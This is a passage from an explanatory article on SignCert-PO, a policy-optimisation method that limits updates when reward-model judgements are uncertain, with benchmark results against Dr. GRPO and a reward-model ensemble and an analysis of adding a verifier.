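| C (wrong) | 4 | 10 | 0.4 | −0.50 |
| D (wrong) | −3 | 5 | 0.6 | −0.75 |

C's unusual features turn its large positive advantage into a negative one, and the mistaken penalty on B shrinks. But the method doesn't take correctness into account, so if C had been a correct but unusual solution, the update would have discouraged it too.

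Ono and colleagues tested the method without a verifier on summarisation and instruction following. The table shows how often a separate judge preferred the model's answer to one written by a person. The ensemble method uses three smaller reward models and lowers the reward when they disagree.

| Task and model | Before reinforcement learning | Dr. GRPO | Ensemble | SignCert-PO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
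| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7% | 21.0% | 6.1% | 60.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3% | 66.9% | 59.6% | 66.0% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2% | 63.6% | 38.1% | 72.0% |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6% | 89.9% | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8% | 26.9% | 38.3% | 48.6% |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9% | 42.3% | 46.9% | 50.8% |

SignCert-PO beat Dr. GRPO in five of the six settings, and its time per training step was about the same. The largest gain came with the smallest model, whose reward model was also small. The ensemble beat Dr. GRPO only on instruction following, perhaps partly because its members were smaller than the single reward model.

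Ono and colleagues chose the settings for every method using the same judge that produced the final scores, and several of the ensemble results come from single runs. SignCert-PO kept the reward model from steering training toward worse outputs, but the reward model's accuracy stayed at only about 60%.

Nobody has tested the method with a verifier in these experiments, but the formula suggests how it would behave. If the reward is v + λs, the advantage includes a verifier term that doesn't depend on w, and the distance becomes

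$$\Delta_j = \frac{|(v_j - \bar v) + \lambda\, w\cdot(h_j - \bar h)|}{\lambda\,\lVert h_j - \bar h\rVert}.$$

When λ is small, the verifier term makes most advantage signs in a mixed group hard to reverse. In a uniform group, that term is zero and λ cancels, so Δ is the same as it would be without a verifier. With a fixed ε, the method would therefore act mainly in uniform groups, where nothing else checks the reward model's mistakes. But Ono and colleagues set ε from each batch, so a developer would need to calculate it from the uniform groups alone to avoid discounting reliable advantages in mixed groups.
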